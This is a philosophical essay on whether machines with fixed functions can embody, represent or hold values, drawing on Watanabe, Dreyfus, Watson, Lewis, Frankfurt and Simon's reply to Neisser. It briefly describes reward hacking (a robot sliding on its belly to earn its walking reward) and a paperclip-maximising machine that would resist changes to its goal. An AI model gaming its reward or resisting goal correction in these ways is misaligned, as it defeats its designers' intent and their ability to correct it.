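# Whether machines with fixed functions can embody or represent values

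## The question and the argument behind it

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed since the early decades of computing about whether a machine can have values or can only pursue the ends that people give it. The dispute is partly about what it takes for anything to matter to a creature, a question in the philosophy of mind, and partly about how artifacts take on the purposes of their makers and users, a question in the philosophy of technology.

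Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition by computer, stated the sceptical side briefly in a paper for a 1965 symposium in Lausanne. He suggested "that a man has values while a machine has objectives". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus translated and quoted the remark in his 1972 book criticising artificial intelligence.

An objective here is a standard that someone can write down before the machine starts work. Engineers usually write it as an objective function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and then build or train the system to make that number as high as possible. For a program that plans delivery routes, an outcome is a set of routes and the number might be the fuel saved. Economists use one kind of objective function, the utility function, to rank outcomes by how strongly someone prefers them.

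Watanabe denied that such a rule amounts to a system of values, arguing that people draw their objectives from their values, while a machine's objective has no values underlying it. He granted that a machine can pursue an objective just as a person can, once someone has set it. His remark is also compatible with a machine that serves human values without having any, and with one that holds information about what is good or bad for somebody. Watanabe thought this difference between people and machines was permanent, but a contrast between people and the machines of 1965 cannot establish that by itself.

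### Four claims about a machine

Someone who says a machine "has values" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that the machine has a function. A thing's function is what it is for. A maker or user may assign it, as with a can opener, or it may be explained by natural selection or the upkeep of a living body, as with a heart. A function is fixed when it comes from outside a system and the system cannot revise it. A smoke alarm that stays silent through every fire because its sensor is badly designed still has the function of warning people, because the manufacturer made it for that.

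A machine embodies a value by design when its makers built it so that normal use serves a value they intended. The faulty alarm does not embody a value, because its designers intended safety but ordinary use of it does not make anyone safer. The steel guard over the blade of a circular saw does embody one, because its designers put it there to protect the user's fingers and it does so in normal use.

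The guard, however, has no state that varies with how well or badly anything is going, so it neither represents value nor tracks it. To represent value is to have an internal state that stands for how good or bad something is, and that can be wrong about it. To track value is to respond reliably to what is good or bad, with or without such a state. A chess program does represent value, though only how good a position is for winning at chess. It gives each position a number for how promising it is for one side, and the number can be wrong, as when the program rates a position as won and its opponent mates it five moves later.

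Few people would add that the program minds losing. That would mean it values something, or takes something to matter in a way that guides choice, attention and feeling. Accounts of valuing differ over which of these are essential, and some of the disagreement about machines is about this.

These claims do not build on one another. People value their friends although, on most views, nobody made people for a purpose. A company that documents how carefully it designed a product for privacy has shown, at most, that the product embodies privacy. A researcher who finds a signal inside a neural network that rises when things go well has some evidence that the network represents value, but would need a further argument to show that it values anything. Watanabe's remark, read strictly, is only about valuing.

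### The argument in four premises

The case against machine values also needs the notion of an aim. An aim, or goal, is a state that a system's behaviour tends towards and returns to when something disturbs it. Nothing in this definition requires a mind. As *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, recounts, the cyberneticists of the 1940s helped to separate goal-directed organisation from conscious intention, so that one can speak of a device's aims without supposing that the device has thoughts about them. The argument then runs:

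1. Valuing takes several aims that the valuer weighs against one another.
2. The weighing must be flexible, and no fixed objective allows that.
3. A machine's function comes from outside it, so its aims are not its own.
4. Only evolved, self-maintaining organisms have aims that are their own and integrated in this way.

Therefore machines cannot value.

Self-maintenance here means that a living system continually produces and repairs its own parts. The literature calls this autopoiesis.

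The conclusion covers every machine that anyone could build, and only premise 4 is that general. Someone who accepts the other premises but rejects premise 4 can still conclude that a machine with a fixed objective, working for purposes that other people chose, does not value anything, but not that no machine could. The argument also makes two unstated assumptions. The first is that a valuer's aims must be its own in the sense of premise 3, meaning that they must originate with the valuer. This needs defending, since a person can take a job for the money and end up caring about the employer's cause, even though that aim came from outside. The second is that no machine could be self-maintaining in the relevant way. If engineers could build a machine that made and repaired its own parts, a defender of the argument would have to rely on the word "evolved" and explain why a history of natural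 selection should make the difference.

This version of the argument combines ideas from several authors, few of whom hold every premise. Much of premise 1 comes from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's objection that machines have a single motive, and much of premise 2 from Dreyfus's case that human concerns are too indeterminate to list. The philosopher Mary Midgley gives premise 1 a biological background in *Purpose, Meaning & Darwinism*, where she writes that human beings are "not purpose-built knowledge-machines, but composite creatures", with a natural need to reconcile the conflicting tendencies that evolution left them. She also holds that good and evil are natural properties that appear once there are organisms with needs, just as aeronautical properties appear once something flies. This supports the idea that organisms have a good of their own, but not the word "only" in premise 4,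 and Midgley does not argue in that work that machines cannot value.

Premise 3 is an old idea. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) contrasts an oak, which grows, feeds and reproduces by its own nature, with an artefact, whose end its makers impose and its users sustain. The wood in a bed has its own nature, and can burn or rot, but being a bed is not part of that nature. The paper applies the same division to AI, whose computational objectives come from training, deployment and institutions, whatever the underlying materials do by themselves. This is the strictest version of the premise, since it follows from what an artefact is. *A Matter of Time* makes a looser claim, that in conventional present-day machines the goals, the repair and the interpretation of symbols all remain "predominantly externally anchored". The paper explicitly presents this as a claim about current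 design, not about what the materials rule out, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect a machine with its own goals within a decade.

Even writers sympathetic to premise 4 disagree about it. Heylighen (2026) gives the fullest single-author statement of the whole argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, tracing values to self-maintenance and natural selection. He denies that AI systems have any inherent values, though he allows them "acquired preferences". Others keep the link to life but do not rule out machines. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that computation alone cannot make a system's internal states significant to the system itself, and that the missing ingredients are metabolism and self-organisation. They write more about consciousness than valuing, and they leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. *Interoceptive machine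 framework* (2026), a proposal for machines that regulate internal variables as bodies do, describes the range of opinion among enactivists, who hold that minds arise from a living body's active dealings with its surroundings. The strong camp ties autonomy to metabolic self-production and so tends to deny that current artificial systems have it. A "soft" camp accepts synthetic forms of self-maintenance that need not copy biological metabolism. On the soft view, premise 4 is false as it stands, because it should refer to "self-maintaining systems" rather than "organisms".

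### Five test cases

Five examples test different premises. The simplest is a thermostat, which switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the thermostat brings the temperature back, so it has an aim in the sense defined above. This is its only aim, and the householder chose the setting. If its wiring corrodes, it does nothing to fix the damage. All four premises count against the thermostat, and almost nobody disputes the conclusion.

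A chess program is a harder case for premise 1. Older programs score a position on considerations such as the pieces on the board, king safety and pawn structure, and will give up some of one for enough of another. Many newer programs use a neural network to calculate the score. Both kinds trade many things off, but all for the sake of winning. Depending on what premise 1 requires, this could count as weighing several aims or as pursuing one aim with a complicated measure of progress.

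The bacterium is the opposite case. As Heylighen describes it, a swimming bacterium that senses less food or more poison changes direction, and keeps doing so until it is heading towards the food and away from the poison. Nobody set it this task, and it evolved and maintains itself, so it meets every condition on origins in premise 4. Yet its repertoire is small, and it is doubtful whether turning away from poison and towards food amounts to flexible weighing. If the bacterium values food, then valuing requires much less than premises 1 and 2 suggest. If it does not, then life and evolution are not enough for valuing, and anyone defending the argument has to explain what organisms like us have in addition, and why a machine could not have it.

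The robot trained by reward introduces learning. A reward is a number that a learning system receives after an action and learns to increase over time. Suppose engineers want a four-legged robot to walk. They write a rule that gives higher rewards for forward movement and lower rewards for falls, let the robot try movements more or less at random, and use a learning procedure that makes highly rewarded movements more likely. Nobody programs the gait. The rule may fail to capture what the engineers wanted, and the robot may earn its reward by sliding forward on its belly, which researchers call reward hacking. Its function is still to walk, since its makers built it for that, but its behaviour tends towards something else, so its function and its aim differ. Under premise 3, a machine whose function comes from outside has aims that are not its own. The sliding robot shows that this step needs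 an argument, because nobody intended its aim. This does not show that the aim is the robot's own, since the engineers also wrote the rule that rewarded the sliding.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its criteria of success come from the system or from outside. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the field that trains systems by reward. He and Rafiee find that the field resembles enactive thinking in its emphasis on action, feedback and agent-centred evaluation, but they warn against treating the two as equivalent. A robot might become very good at judging which movements will bring reward, for example, without having had any part in setting the standard for reward.

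The last case is the language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer as they want. In the first stage, the network predicts the next word in a large body of human writing, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. In a common form of the further stage, people rate the model's answers and the ratings serve as a reward. Unlike a thermostat, the finished system can discuss right and wrong at length and state preferences of its own, and it can take on a new task whenever a user asks for one. Its function is therefore harder to call "fixed" than a chess program's.

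Rafiee and Sutton nevertheless answer no to both questions for language models. In their view, these models learn by imitating patterns in human text and cannot evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. This description fits the prediction stage best. Once developers add training by reward, a language model is partly the same kind of case as the robot, and a flat no to the first question is harder to defend. Their answer to the second question is better supported, because the human raters or the developer's scoring rules still supply the standard.

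### What hangs on the answer

If a machine values something, events can go well or badly from its own point of view, and on many views that gives it interests. Ethicists call a being whose interests matter morally a moral patient. Moore and Gottlieb, in *What does it mean to have a value?*, a lecture for a Stanford course, distinguish this from moral agency, the capacity to act rightly or wrongly. A rabbit may have no duties, but it may still be wrong to make it suffer. A machine could in principle also be a moral patient without being a moral agent. A commentary carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) argued that if future machines will have needs and understand them, installing our values in them would amount to advocating slavery. That seems too quick, since parents also instil values in children, who have needs of their own, and we do not generally call this slavery. But the comparison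 with children assumes that the machines could be wronged, and it loses much of its point if machines cannot value anything.

The answer also affects what developers can mean when they say they want to give a machine human values. If the argument above is sound, they can mean that the machine embodies human values, so that normal use serves them, or that it represents those values accurately enough to act on them, but not that it will come to care about what people care about. Moore and Gottlieb ask whether it matters if a system that reproduces people's moral judgments is making its own judgments or only predicting other people's. One reason they offer for thinking it does is that we care how other people reason as well as how they behave. The difference also matters in practice, because a system that only predicts would have less information to base its answer on when people have not yet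 formed a judgment about a situation, even though the two kinds of system might be impossible to tell apart in familiar situations.

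## What it takes to value something

Whether valuing something requires having several aims depends on what valuing is, and philosophers disagree about that. Rossi and colleagues list the usual accounts, on which to value a thing is to desire it, to desire to desire it, to believe it valuable, to care about it, or to be in some combination of these states. They reject all of these and propose that to value a thing is to have a sentiment towards it. The choice of account matters a great deal for machines, because a thermostat may qualify as valuing something under one of them, but it is doubtful whether any existing machine qualifies under some of the others.

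### Wanting

On the simplest account, someone values a thing if and only if they want it. Ralph Barton Perry defended a broad version of this account in *General Theory of Value*, where he counted liking, willing and seeking as forms of interest and held that any object of interest has value because of that interest. Krude's master's thesis, *Valuation* (2025), which builds on Heylighen's work, starts from a similar idea. A safety rope has value for someone working at a height because it serves the goal of staying alive. Without a goal, no state would be better or worse for the worker, and with one, some states are nearer to the goal than others. Krude therefore begins by assuming that valuing and having a goal always go together, but later adds a first-person side to valuing to deal with the case of a malfunctioning bacterium.

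On this account a machine needs only an aim, so the thermostat passes, along with the bacterium and the chess program. The robot that learned to slide on its belly passes too, but it is less obvious what it wants. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a standard learning method, Q-learning, that makes the difficulty clear. The system keeps a number for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow, and corrects it after acting:

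new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Here α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later reward counts. Suppose the robot's estimate for sliding is 2. It slides and receives a reward of 1, and its best next action has an estimate of 4. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 4 − 2), or 2.26. After thousands of these corrections, the robot slides because sliding has the highest estimate. If the engineers then switched off the learning and the reward, it would go on sliding. One could say that the robot wants reward and slides to get it, or that it wants to slide and acquired this want through reward.

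Aronowitz thinks that neither number captures everything that humans and other animals value, because values also affect how we divide up our options. In her example, Masha has given up the Jewish religious law she grew up with, but still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. A robot's designers often divide up its options for it.

The usual objection to the wanting account is that it counts too many things as valued. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who, while losing badly, has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player wants to injure his opponent but sees no value in it, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. One could reply that a real desire includes a positive evaluation of its object. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts this view with the common one that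 desires are states that motivate. This reply would deal with the squash player and probably exclude the thermostat, but it would also build into wanting the valuing that the account was supposed to explain.

### Wanting to want

David Lewis proposed that to value something is to want to want it. This excludes unwelcome urges. An addict who hates his craving wants the drug but does not want to want it, so he does not value it. The person must also want the desire for its own sake. A man who wants to enjoy opera only because his employer enjoys it does not value opera in Lewis's sense.

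The idea that valuing something is wanting to want it was part of a larger theory, which Lewis (1999) set out in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper first published in 1989. In this theory, a thing is a value, roughly, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Because the theory explains value by our attitudes, it needs an account of valuing that does not already mention value, and wanting to want meets that need.

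To value something, a machine would have to have wants about its own wants, so it would need some way of representing them. The thermostat, the bacterium, the chess program and the walking robot have neither. A language model can write that it wishes it cared more about accuracy, but the sentence would count only if it expressed a want the model has.

It would not be hard to build a device that formally qualifies, however. Suppose an engineer adds a second controller to the thermostat, which lowers the setting to 16 degrees at night and restores it if anyone tampers with it. The device now has an aim about what its other aim should be. If aims are wants, it wants to want 16 degrees, but few people would say that it values the cold.

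Watson had made the underlying objection in 1975, against Harry Frankfurt's early work on free will. Frankfurt held that we identify with a desire by having a higher-order desire for it to move us to act. Watson replied that higher-order desires are only more desires, and that adding them to a conflict does not show why any of them is more the person's own than the others. Frankfurt had already seen that the orders of desire could go on without end, and held that a decisive commitment can stop the series. Watson argued that, in that case, the commitment explains the identification and the higher-order desires are not needed to explain it.

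Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues against the idea by appealing to ordinary judgments. Many people who read about Sandra, a heroin addict who wishes she could stop craving the drug, think that the craving is not part of her true self. As his title indicates, Knobe does not think the order of the desires explains this. In a hypothetical case that supports him, a boy whose family has taught him to despise reading longs for books and wishes he didn't. His second-order desire is to stop wanting books, but many of us would say that he values them and has not yet admitted it.

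### Judging good

In *Free Agency*, Watson argues that to value something is to think it good. He defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, put forward as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". These values make up the person's valuational system, which combines with their factual beliefs to produce judgments about what to do, all things considered. Watson distinguishes this from the motivational system, which is whatever actually moves them to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because if someone were never inclined to act on an alleged value, that would be evidence that they did not hold it.

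To value something in Watson's sense, a machine would have to rank states of affairs by their worth, and the ranking would have to influence what it does. The chess program ranks positions and acts on the ranking, but it ranks them by the prospect of winning and doesn't evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. The bacterium doesn't meet the standard either, and on Watson's view, no non-human animal does. He says we normally think animals have appetites and perhaps passions, but no valuational system. A set of study questions from Oxford University Press' *Gary Watson* mentions the worry that his account of free agency is too demanding even for some people, such as children and people with Alzheimer's disease. The same worry applies to his account of valuing. A two-year-old who screams when someone takes away her blanket seems to value it, even if she can't say anything about the good life.

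Of the five test cases, the language model comes closest to valuing something, because it can state principles and apply them to new situations. But Watson also says that wanting something because of one's upbringing is not the same as valuing it. His example is a man who was raised to recoil from divorce and still does, although he sees no justification for staying married. Someone who thinks a language model's refusals come only from training could say that they don't express values either. However, Watson's distinction depends on whether one now judges the attitude to be justified, so having been trained does not by itself disqualify the model, just as having had an upbringing does not disqualify people.

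Watson later decided that he had conflated valuing something with judging it good. Kubala (2017) reports this in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, along with an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir. One can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally or practically invested in them. Most of us could list many such things, because we can judge any number of things good but have limited time and feeling to give them.

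### Caring, vulnerability and sentiment

The remaining accounts are attempts to explain what this investment is. In his later work, Frankfurt identifies it with caring. Someone cares about a thing if they want it and are committed to wanting it, so they are disposed to keep the desire alive when it fades or when they decide to satisfy another desire first. They also gain when the thing does well and lose when it does badly. Suppose I want to see a film tonight and the cinema closes. If I shrug and forget about it, I wanted to see the film but did not care about seeing it.

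To value something, a machine would therefore need to keep track of its own motivation and act to preserve it. The thermostat, the chess program, the bacterium and the robot do not do this. A language model's dispositions persist between conversations because its trained parameters do, but the model would also have to be disposed to maintain those dispositions. Whether any model is disposed to do so is an empirical question.

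Samuel Scheffler's account in his 2010 essay "Valuing" combines several conditions. As Kubala sets them out, to value X for its own sake one must:

1. believe that X is good, valuable or worthy;
2. be susceptible to a range of emotions about X, depending on the context;
3. be disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate;
4. be disposed to treat certain considerations about X as reasons for action when deliberating.

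An opera lover, for instance, thinks opera is worthwhile, is elated by a good finale and disappointed by a cancellation, is not embarrassed by either reaction, and gives opera some priority when making plans.

Kubala accepts that the last three conditions matter but denies that the first is necessary. The example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches and learning about the German players, and he despairs when Spain scores in the final. He isn't ashamed of this, but he still says no when asked whether football is a worthy pursuit. To tell whether he values football or only the atmosphere, Kubala would check whether he keeps following matches after the tournament ends. Saying that Rafael implicitly believes football is valuable explains little, because the only evidence for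 the belief would be the emotions and motives it was meant to explain.

If Kubala is right, being able to say that honesty is valuable, even sincerely, would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model to value honesty. Valuing it would depend on whether the model has anything like the emotions and treats them as fitting. The other four test cases seem unlikely to meet these conditions.

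Rossi and colleagues go further in the same direction, proposing that to value something is just to have a sentiment toward it. Philosophers of emotion usually define a sentiment as a lasting disposition to feel different emotions about a thing as its fortunes change. Someone who loves her brother, for example, worries when he is ill, is relieved when he recovers and misses him when he moves abroad. On their view, there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment, and valuing requires neither a belief about the thing's worth nor a desire about one's desires. But a machine without emotional dispositions could not value anything, however well it reasoned.

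### Whether one aim is enough

None of these conditions specifies how many things a valuer must value. Krude explicitly includes a stage of evolution at which an organism values different behaviours as means to a single goal. Lewis requires a want about a want, but both can concern the same thing. Watson requires a ranking of states of affairs, which a single standard can produce. Scheffler requires several emotions, but they can all be about one thing, such as opera.

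Watson's example of a valuer with only one source of motivation is God as traditionally conceived, who acts solely from his own benign judgment. Watson calls him the only free agent without qualification. The example counts against the idea that valuing requires a struggle between rival motives, but it does not show that a single aim is enough, since a benign God might care about many things. Watson also suspects that when a person's standpoint splits severely enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. If so, too much plurality can threaten valuing.

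A more familiar case is a person devoted to one cause, such as a linguist who spends her life recording a language with a dozen elderly speakers left. She is not entirely single-minded, since she gets hungry and has tastes. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, an essay on Lewis's ethics and his theory of rational choice, remarks that even a saint may prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate when nothing else is at stake. So no real person is a clean counterexample to premise 1. But suppose an illness gradually removes the linguist's other concerns, until she eats only to keep working. She still grieves when a speaker dies and is still delighted by an unrecorded verb. Her relation to the language has not changed, so it would be strange to say that she stopped valuing it when the last of her other concerns disappeared. We might well think her life had become a poor one, but that is a separate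 question from whether she values the language.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known mechanical equivalent is a very capable machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On the wanting account, it values paperclips. Lewis's and Frankfurt's conditions are harder to apply. The machine wants to go on wanting paperclips, and would resist attempts to change its goal, because it would make fewer if it stopped. But it wants this only as a means to more paperclips, and Lewis's condition concerns what one wants to want for its own sake. Watson's account requires it to judge paperclips worth making, and it need not have any opinion about that. Scheffler's account and the sentiment account exclude it unless it has emotions. Several of these accounts may exclude the machine, but none does so because it has only one aim.

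The best case for premise 1 starts from the observation that we learn how much something matters to someone from what they would give up for it. If a man says that his friends matter to him but would not miss a television programme to visit one in hospital, we doubt him. Giving something up for a friend requires caring about something else as well. Watson's example of two men who avoid sex can strengthen this point. One has chosen celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him, but regards giving up sex as at least a small loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and believes he loses nothing by resisting them. Sacrifice in this sense seems impossible for the paperclip machine. It would melt down a cathedral for the steel, but this would be no sacrifice, because it never cared about cathedrals.

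A machine whose only aim is to make paperclips still faces trade-offs, because its steel and time are limited. It can make a thousand paperclips today, or use the steel for a factory that will make more next year if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it must choose between 100 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 250 or none. If it values each additional paperclip equally, it will take the gamble, which is worth 125 on average. If the value it places on paperclips rises with the square root of their number, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble about 7.9, so it will take the certain 100. Either way it gives up something it values. Lewis's theory of rational choice, on which agents should maximise expected value, applies to this machine just as it does to someone with twenty goals.

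A defender of premise 1 can answer that giving up paperclips for the sake of paperclips does not show how much paperclips matter. This is partly right. The machine would make the same choices whether we scored each paperclip as 1 or as 1,000, so there is no fact about how much it values them on an absolute scale. But the same is true of people, whose choices would not change if we multiplied every number in their utility functions by 1,000. Their choices show how much they value one thing compared with another. That comparison requires at least two valued things, but this is a much weaker claim than premise 1.

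Addiction raises a different problem for this test. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge 2014) describes addicts who know that they will lose family, friends and job if they take the drug again, and take it anyway. They need not like the drug or expect pleasure from it, and many relapse long after withdrawal is over, so they are not just avoiding its miseries. Judged by what they give up, such people value the drug above nearly everything. This seems wrong if an addict disowns the craving, and every account above except the wanting account can explain why. Giving up a lot for something is therefore not enough to show that one values it. Kubala suggests a better test for whether we value something for its own sake, which is whether we would feel a loss if we had to abandon it and could get the same benefits elsewhere. The devoted linguist would pass that test even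 with no other concerns. So premise 1 is probably false as a claim about all possible valuers. It may still be true that human valuing nearly always involves several aims, and that a good human life depends on this.

### Whether valuing needs feeling

Kubala's test includes a sense of loss, which raises the question of whether the loss has to be felt. Some philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies the structure of experience, hold that it does. According to Drummond, they claim that valuing a thing or a situation necessarily involves feeling or emotion. Drummond adds that we experience things as having value before we make any judgment about their value.

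The most persuasive argument that valuing requires feeling is a case where the feeling is missing. A father might provide for his daughter, judge that her welfare is worth any trouble and never waver, yet be someone who would feel nothing if she died. He is conscientious about her, but it sounds wrong to say that she matters to him. Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, connects loving people and valuing things with being liable to a distinctively personal kind of regret, which reflects how far our attachments make us who we are. The father is not liable to this regret. *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value* argues that emotions are ways of acknowledging a thing as valuable or the reverse, and so of making its value count, and that they do not make us aware of value at all. If emotions were just a way of noticing that something is good or bad, another kind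 of detector could replace them, in the father or in a machine. But if the paper is right, a machine with perfect information about what is good for people could still lack the response that valuing consists in.

The best reply is that the example removes much more than a feeling, because it also changes the man's attention, memory and conduct. A man who felt nothing at his daughter's death would presumably sleep normally that night, go to work the next morning, and never go over what he might have done differently. If he instead could not concentrate, kept returning to her letters and gave up plans that no longer seemed worth making, it would be much harder to deny that he valued her, even if we stipulate that none of it felt like anything to him. We may therefore have concluded that he did not value her because this pattern of response was missing, rather than because the experience was.

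Feeling is not sufficient for valuing. In *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, a discussion of the philosopher David Velleman's work, Justin D'Arms points out that something can strike you as funny on a particular occasion though it isn't funny by your own standards. Your sense of humour is a more stable subset of your tendencies to laugh. If valuing differs from reacting in how stable the responses are and how they fit together, the difference is a kind of organisation, which a machine could in principle have.

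Theories of what feelings do can also support either side. Carruthers's *On Valence* discusses valence, the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of emotions, desires and moods. Many researchers think it gives humans and other animals a common scale for intuitive decisions, so that a tired, hungry animal can compare resting with eating. On one theory, valence is a kind of command directed at the experience, "more of this" or "less of this". Carruthers prefers the theory that it represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. Both theories describe a job that valence does, and an engineer could try to build a machine state that does a similar one. Someone who thinks that valuing needs feeling can reply that in animals felt states do this job, and that nobody has shown that an unfelt state could do all of it.

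Emotion can mean a pattern of response or a conscious experience. The case that valuing requires the pattern is strong, since otherwise a reader who admires the sagas but never opens them would count as valuing them. The case for requiring the experience is weaker. Part of its appeal may come from the moral thought that nobody can hurt a being that feels nothing, but that thought is about welfare. If it is correct and valuing does not require conscious feeling, a machine could value something without thereby having interests that we ought to protect.

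If valuing needs conscious feeling, then no machine values anything unless it is conscious, and giving the paperclip machine fifty more aims would make no difference. If the pattern is enough, whether a machine values something depends on how it works, and may be a matter of degree. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, treats having an attitude, including valuing, as primarily a matter of having a certain profile of dispositions, and a machine might match part of such a profile. He also observes, in *Desiring, valuing, and believing good* (2012), that it takes an unusual psychology to want something without believing that it would be good, or to believe that it would be good without wanting it. Machines may well have unusual psychologies. A language model might have the judgments and very little of the motivation, and a robot trained by reward might have the reverse,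 so both would be hard to describe in a vocabulary that we developed for people, in whom the two usually come together.

Saying that valuing requires conscious feeling also causes trouble for the other side of the argument. A bacterium would then almost certainly not value its food, even though it evolved and maintains itself.

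## Neisser's objection that machines have one motive, and Simon's reply

Even if a being with one aim could value something, machines might be too single-minded to think as people do. The American psychologist Ulric Neisser made this objection in "The Imitation of Man by Machine" (*Science*, 1963). He argued that human thinking has three features missing from every program written or planned at the time. It is part of a cumulative process of growth, and contributes to it. It begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that association. And, like almost everything people do, it serves several motives at once.

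Neisser described these features as interrelated. The last of them matters because he applied it to thinking as well as to behaviour. For example, someone giving a talk watches her listeners' faces and wants to please and impress them as well as inform them. Her motives affect which examples come to mind and when she decides that she has said enough. A program whose only goal was to inform might produce the same talk word for word, but would have arrived at it differently. So a machine could match human performance without thinking as people do.

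Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped write some of the first programs for playing chess and proving theorems, replied four years later in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967). He accepted most of Neisser's description, agreeing that development played a small role in existing programs and emotion almost none, and that most programs seemed to have a single top-level goal. But he thought this was because programmers had kept things simple, and that the same basic kind of program could serve several motives and have something like emotions.

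### Why the programs looked single-minded

The programs Simon had in mind took one small step at a time, under the control of a hierarchy of routines. In his example, a routine for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls on one routine for walking the length of a block and another for crossing an intersection. The block-walking routine calls for a step with the left foot and then the right, repeating until the block ends. Each of these steps serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block.

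Simon believed that the human brain also works serially, at least where attention is involved. People can attend to only a few things at once. He also argued that if many parts of a system worked in parallel and depended on each other, something would have to coordinate them, and the coordinator would work serially. That is why he thought you need a kind of supervising program to pat your head while rubbing your stomach. He therefore had to explain how something that does roughly one thing at a time could serve many ends, and couldn't answer Neisser by saying that people pursue many goals in parallel and machines could do the same. If his explanation works, it doesn't matter much whether he was right about the brain, since serving several ends should be easier for a parallel system than for a serial one.

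### Stopping, queuing and combining goals

A system with several goals has to be able to stop working on one of them. Simon listed four ways for this to happen, and chess programs already used mechanisms of this kind. A program can stop searching for a move when it finds what it was looking for, such as a checkmate, or when it finds something good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn. Simon called settling for a good enough result "satisficing". A program can also stop when a set amount of time has passed, and play the best move it has found so far, or when it has tried a certain set of methods and they have all failed. Simon called these last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but a program can follow these rules without feeling anything.

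Once goals can end, the system can also queue them. If an animal becomes hungry while building a nest, the system can queue the goal of finding food until the nest-building routine stops. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, it can instead follow a fixed timetable. Simon noted that a queue works only if meeting all the needs takes a small fraction of the time available. If finding water took three hours out of every four and finding food took six out of every twelve, the animal would need 125% of its day. Each goal must also enter the queue early enough for the animal to achieve it in time.

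Queues do not fully answer Neisser, because he said that people serve several motives at the same time, and a queue serves them in turn. Simon answered that a single goal can include many criteria. His example is a hungry gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats roast beef with a knife and fork. The beef has been cooked and legally bought. Simon saw no need to pick out one of these conditions as the real goal. The man's goal could equally be described as satisfying his hunger or as dining in his dinner jacket. The chess programs of the time already chose moves by several criteria, and Simon thought that they could consider others, even aesthetic ones.

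But it is doubtful that every criterion is a motive. The same chess programs considered only legal moves, but nobody would say that they were motivated by respect for the rules. A criterion may only rule out some of the options found in a search for something else. It is more like a motive if the system will also act to meet it. If the gentleman's jacket is at the cleaner's, he might go and fetch it, or borrow one from a friend. Simon acknowledged that hunger might in some sense be more fundamental than the jacket, but said that he was concerned only with the conditions that determine when a routine stops. Those conditions are enough to explain how one action can satisfy several standards at once. To show that a machine can have several motives, he needed a case where the goals are more independent of each other than a chess program's criteria, which all serve winning.

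### Hunger, thirst and interruption

Hunger and thirst provide that case. They also show why queuing is not enough in a dangerous or changeable environment, where some goals cannot wait for the current routine to finish. For these goals, Simon added an interrupt system. Part of the system must check more or less continuously for conditions that need a quick response. When it finds one, it must be able to interrupt the current activity, which the system may resume later or abandon.

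In Simon's version for bodily needs, each drive rises with the number of hours since the animal last satisfied it, and interrupts what the animal is doing when it reaches a threshold. Drives usually rise faster for things the body stores less of. Simon gave no numbers, but suppose that thirst rises by 3 units an hour and hunger by 1, that both start at zero, and that each interrupts at 12. If the animal drinks whenever thirst interrupts, and drinking returns thirst to zero, thirst will interrupt at hours 4, 8 and 12. Hunger will also reach its threshold at hour 12, so the system needs another rule to decide which comes first.

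The thresholds also have to suit the environment. Suppose the animal dies when its thirst reaches 30, which takes ten hours without water. A threshold of 12 leaves it six hours to find water. That is enough near a river, but if the nearest water is seven hours away, the animal will die on the way unless its threshold is 9 or lower.

This system has no top-level goal in the sense that the walking program does. Neither drive serves the other, and when one interrupts, it replaces the current hierarchy of goals with a new one. The reason an animal has these drives is different from what the drives aim at, so the fact that both serve survival does not make survival the real goal. Survival may explain why natural selection produced thirst, or why an engineer would copy it, but the mechanism contains no routine for surviving that calls on a routine for drinking. It would work the same way in an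 animal that did not benefit from drinking.

### Emotion as interruption

Simon also used the interrupt system to answer Neisser's point about emotion. Besides bodily needs, a sudden change in the surroundings can interrupt, as can a thought or memory that arouses anxiety. When someone hears a bang behind them, their current goals give way to new ones. Their autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart and other organs automatically, prepares the body for action, and they feel this arousal as fear or alarm. Simon put the change of goals first in this sequence. He cited evidence that animals can lose many of the connections between the brain and the autonomic system and still display normal emotional behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour does not depend on bodily arousal.

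On this theory, emotion is mostly useful. For example, a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and carries out an elaborate drill. Behaviour becomes disorganised when a disturbance is intense and persistent, because it keeps interrupting the person's response to it. The theory also predicts that emotion will decline with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. An experienced cyclist has combined the two tasks into one goal, to talk while staying upright, so he is interrupted less often and has less to be alarmed about.

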